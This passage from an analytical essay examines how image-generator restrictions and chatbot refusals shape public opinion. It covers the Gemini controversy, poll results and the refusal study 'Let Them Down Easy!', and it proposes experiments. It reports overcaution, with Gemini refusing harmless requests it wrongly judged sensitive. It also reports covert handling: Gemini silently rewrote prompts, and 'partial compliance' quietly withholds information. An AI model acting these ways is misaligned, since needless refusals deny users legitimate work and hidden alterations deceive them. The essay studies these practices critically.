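Yitz advised companies to admit when they are blocking something because they fear being sued, and expected users to resent that less than being told that the company knows what is good for them. Companies seem not to have taken this advice. Gao and colleagues read the policies of 14 AI tools in late 2024 and found general statements about user safety and responsible development, but no clear explanation of why the companies moderate content.

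Yitz also wanted researchers to use different names for different kinds of safety work and to explain to journalists what research on severe risks is for.

The most doubtful advice was to restrict models in ways that users notice less. Yitz thought a model that had never learned to make sexual pictures would seem less oppressive to people than one that refused to show them. But when Stability AI took that approach two months later with Stable Diffusion 2.0, users still complained about censorship.

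A commenter had already objected on ethical grounds that this amounted to advice on getting censorship past people, and argued that companies should make their restrictions obvious so that users can trust that nothing else is going on. The largest public row over an image generator's restrictions so far supports this view, because it began with changes that users couldn't see.

### Gemini's altered pictures

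In early February 2024, Google added image generation, including images of people, to its chatbot Gemini. Images such as those of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings caused outrage, as did Gemini's apparent refusal to make images of white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after the launch. By then, critics including Elon Musk were calling the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

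Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explains that Gemini added its own interpretation to the user's request, then sent the result to Imagen 2, a separate model that made the picture. Someone who asked for a Viking could therefore get something they hadn't asked for, without seeing the prompt that produced it.

The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). It described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But Google hadn't allowed for requests where a range is clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly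 classified them as sensitive.

Only Gemini's excessive caution resembles a filter's mistake. The soldiers and Vikings came from steering, in which the system makes a picture but changes what it shows. Image models tend to repeat the imbalances in their training data, and Google was right to see this as a problem. But Gemini's correction was so crude that it treated a request for a German army unit in 1943 like one for a present-day football team.

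Steering may also harm a company's reputation more than blocking does. A refusal gives the user only a line of text to complain about, while steering can produce a striking picture that anybody can post, such as one of a Black Nazi soldier.

### From a bad picture to a presidential order

The controversy continued after the pause ended. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that AI must be free of ideological bias. TheWrap's *JD Vance Says AI Will Never Replace Humans* reports that he gave Gemini's Black George Washington as an example and said, "The future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about AI safety."

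The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (July 2025), opens with a similar example. It describes an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and attributes this to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. Google had blamed a badly designed adjustment. In both accounts Google wanted variety, but they differ on whether it knowingly gave up accuracy to get it.

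Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. If a model breaks these terms and the supplier doesn't fix it in time, the supplier must pay to have it removed. The order leaves open whether agencies should apply the same principles to other kinds of AI, so it may not cover image models, even though pictures partly inspired it.

Vance's speech comes closest to confirming Yitz's fear, because it combined a complaint about altered pictures with scorn for "AI safety". But Vance also had reasons for his position that had nothing to do with Gemini's pictures. In the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he argues that heavy regulation would protect established companies and could kill the industry just as it takes off. The executive order doesn't mention AI safety.

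Vance supported stopping predators from preying on children online but opposed stopping adults from reading opinions that a government considers misinformation. On that view, a filter against CSAM is acceptable and one against political pictures is suspect. A company that calls both filters "safety" makes it harder to accept one and reject the other.

### What people want blocked

Polls suggest that most people want AI companies to block more, at least when asked about serious abuse. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) surveyed 1,133 Americans from 8 to 10 January, during the Grok scandal, about what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do.

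| | Would not allow it | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Undressed" images of real adults, such as in underwear or a bikini | 80% | 83% | 77% | 80% |
| Realistic images of public figures | 63% | 65% | 58% | 67% |

The two parties hardly differ. The gap was wider between Donald Trump's voters, 73% of whom opposed undressed images, and Kamala Harris's voters, 85% of whom did.

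More surprisingly, most of the Americans in the poll would have kept the ban on images of public figures that OpenAI dropped in March 2025. The people who complain to a company about refusals are its users, who may want something different from the public as a whole.

In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a second American survey in April, opposition was four points lower on both questions, at 76% and 59%. With about 1,100 people in each survey, changes that small could easily be chance. British respondents were stricter in a YouGov survey during the same scandal, with 87% saying they would bar companies from generating undressed images of adults and 72% saying they would bar realistic images of public figures.

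YouGov also asked Americans in January about the rules on social media. Only 7%, which is still well over ten million adults, thought the major platforms were too strict, and 56% thought they weren't strict enough. This suggests that the public isn't tired of moderation, though the question was about posts rather than AI.

YouGov didn't ask about the refusals people complain about, such as when an image generator rejects a request for a medieval battle or a prompt containing the word "headshot". Someone who supports a ban on fake nudes could still be furious when a filter blocks a drawing of a fox.

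### Who should answer for a harmful picture?

During the Grok scandal, Musk put the responsibility on users, but many people also blamed the company. In a poll reported in *X ‘acting to comply with UK law’ after outcry over sexualised images*, 58% of Britons favoured banning X if it failed to crack down on non-consensual images. *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters* (2026), published by the advocacy outlet The Washington Stand, describes an Institute for Family Studies poll of 6,200 American voters in which a substantial majority wanted AI companies to be regulated and liable for harms.

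Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 Americans, seems to contradict this. Only 12% ranked the platform where the content appeared as the most responsible for harmful political content made with AI. But another 32% ranked it second out of four parties, so about 45% put it in the top half, close to the 50% that random answers would give. The survey was also about political content, where the platform and the maker of the AI are usually different companies, while in Grok's case they had the same owner.

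The scandal doesn't seem to have hurt Musk's reputation much in Britain. YouGov found that 13% of Britons had a favourable view of him and 73% an unfavourable one, about the same as in the previous September. Opinions of X had also barely changed from a year earlier. Both were already so unpopular that their ratings had little room to fall, so a better-liked company could still lose a lot of popularity from a similar scandal.

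### How people take a refusal

The most careful evidence on individual refusals comes from text chatbots. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave 480 Americans eight requests each, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Every request came with a motive for the participant to imagine. A request for classic jokes, for instance, might be for a light-hearted book or for reworking into something offensive. The chatbot then gave one of five kinds of reply:

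- a bare refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- an offer of help with something related
- a vague answer without the useful details, which the researchers call partial compliance
- a full answer

Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for things like helpfulness, frustration and whether they would use the chatbot again. They liked full answers best, even when their imagined motive was harmful, and bare refusals least. Partial compliance lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as a bare refusal did. Giving a reason helped a little, mostly by making the chatbot seem more open.

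One result casts some doubt on the theory that wrongful refusals are what turn people against safety measures. Participants with a harmful motive reacted more negatively to a justified refusal than those with an innocent motive did to a mistaken one. But the participants were role-playing, and a real novelist with a deadline may be angrier about a refusal than someone pretending to write a book.

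Partial compliance is also the least candid of the four alternatives to a full answer, because it holds information back without telling the user. Participants in the experiment had little opportunity to notice this, since each exchange ended after one reply. Image generators do something similar when they quietly tone down a request, and the reaction to Gemini showed how people can respond when they discover that a system has been changing their words. A company that uses a method because it scores well in single exchanges could therefore lose more trust over a year.

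When people can't see the reason for a restriction, they tend to guess at one. One Reddit user in Gao and colleagues' study found that DALL·E rejected the names of Elon Musk and the podcaster Joe Rogan but accepted other famous names, and concluded that the developers were acting on personal bias. Participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, suspected that companies set restrictions more to look good or limit liability than to protect users' wellbeing.

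### False reassurance or backlash?

Filters show little sign of having reassured the public about AI in general. In January 2026, more than three years after filtered image generators became available to the public, 49% of Americans surveyed by YouGov expected AI to have a negative effect on society, while 26% expected a positive one. The scandal may have made those answers more negative than usual.

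People can be pessimistic about AI and still put too much trust in one product. The best example involves developers rather than the public. Those who built apps on Stable Diffusion may have assumed that its filter caught violence. Gao and colleagues also quote a user who was glad that OpenAI "is protecting people" from deepfakes. That user may have overestimated the protection, or may have understood that it covers only OpenAI's own tools.

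The evidence for backlash is stronger, but most of it is about how people feel about a product. Refusals irritate people, make them less willing to use a chatbot again and make some of them suspicious. Restrictions can also become a political issue, as they did with Gemini. None of these studies measured whether being refused a picture makes someone less willing to listen to warnings about severe risks, which is what Yitz feared.

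Both effects could also cancel out in a poll. If visible filters raise trust by ten points in half the population and lower it by ten in the other half, average trust won't change.

### Two experiments

To test for false reassurance, researchers could let people try an image generator, with half of them at random getting a version that visibly blocks some requests. Violence would do as the forbidden subject, so that nobody has to make abusive pictures. Each participant would then guess how many of 100 determined attempts to get a forbidden picture would succeed, and the researchers would compare the guesses with the real number. The results might look like this:

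| | Real successes per 100 attempts | Average guess | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Visible filter | 50 | 10 | 40 |

People should guess lower when there is a filter, because the filter does stop some pictures. In this example it stops 30, but the average guess falls by 50, so 20 points of the drop are false reassurance. Surveying people only about whether they felt safer couldn't separate those 20 points from the 30 that are justified.

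An experiment could test for backlash by refusing a harmless request, such as one for a picture of a knight. One group would be told that the refusal was for safety reasons, another would be told that the company could face legal claims, and a third would get no reason. A fourth group would get the picture. A week later, in what looks like a separate survey, everyone would receive five dollars and choose whether to keep it or give it to researchers working to keep advanced AI under human control.

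If Yitz is right, the group that read the word "safety" should donate least. If all three refused groups donate equally little, the refusals themselves reduce donations, and a more honest label won't help. If all four groups donate the same amount, people probably blame only the product.

The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* between two groups, where about a share *p* of people donate, each group needs roughly

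*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

people. For a difference of five percentage points around a donation rate of 50%, that comes to 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 1,568 per group, or about 6,300 in all. Zheng and colleagues had 480. The researchers should also record each person's politics beforehand, since an effect confined to conservatives, as one of Yitz's commenters predicted, would be easy to miss in the average.

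Having one request for a picture of a knight refused is much less annoying than a year of refusals. A company that runs an image generator could run a more realistic test by giving its users different explanations for refusals and surveying them after several months.
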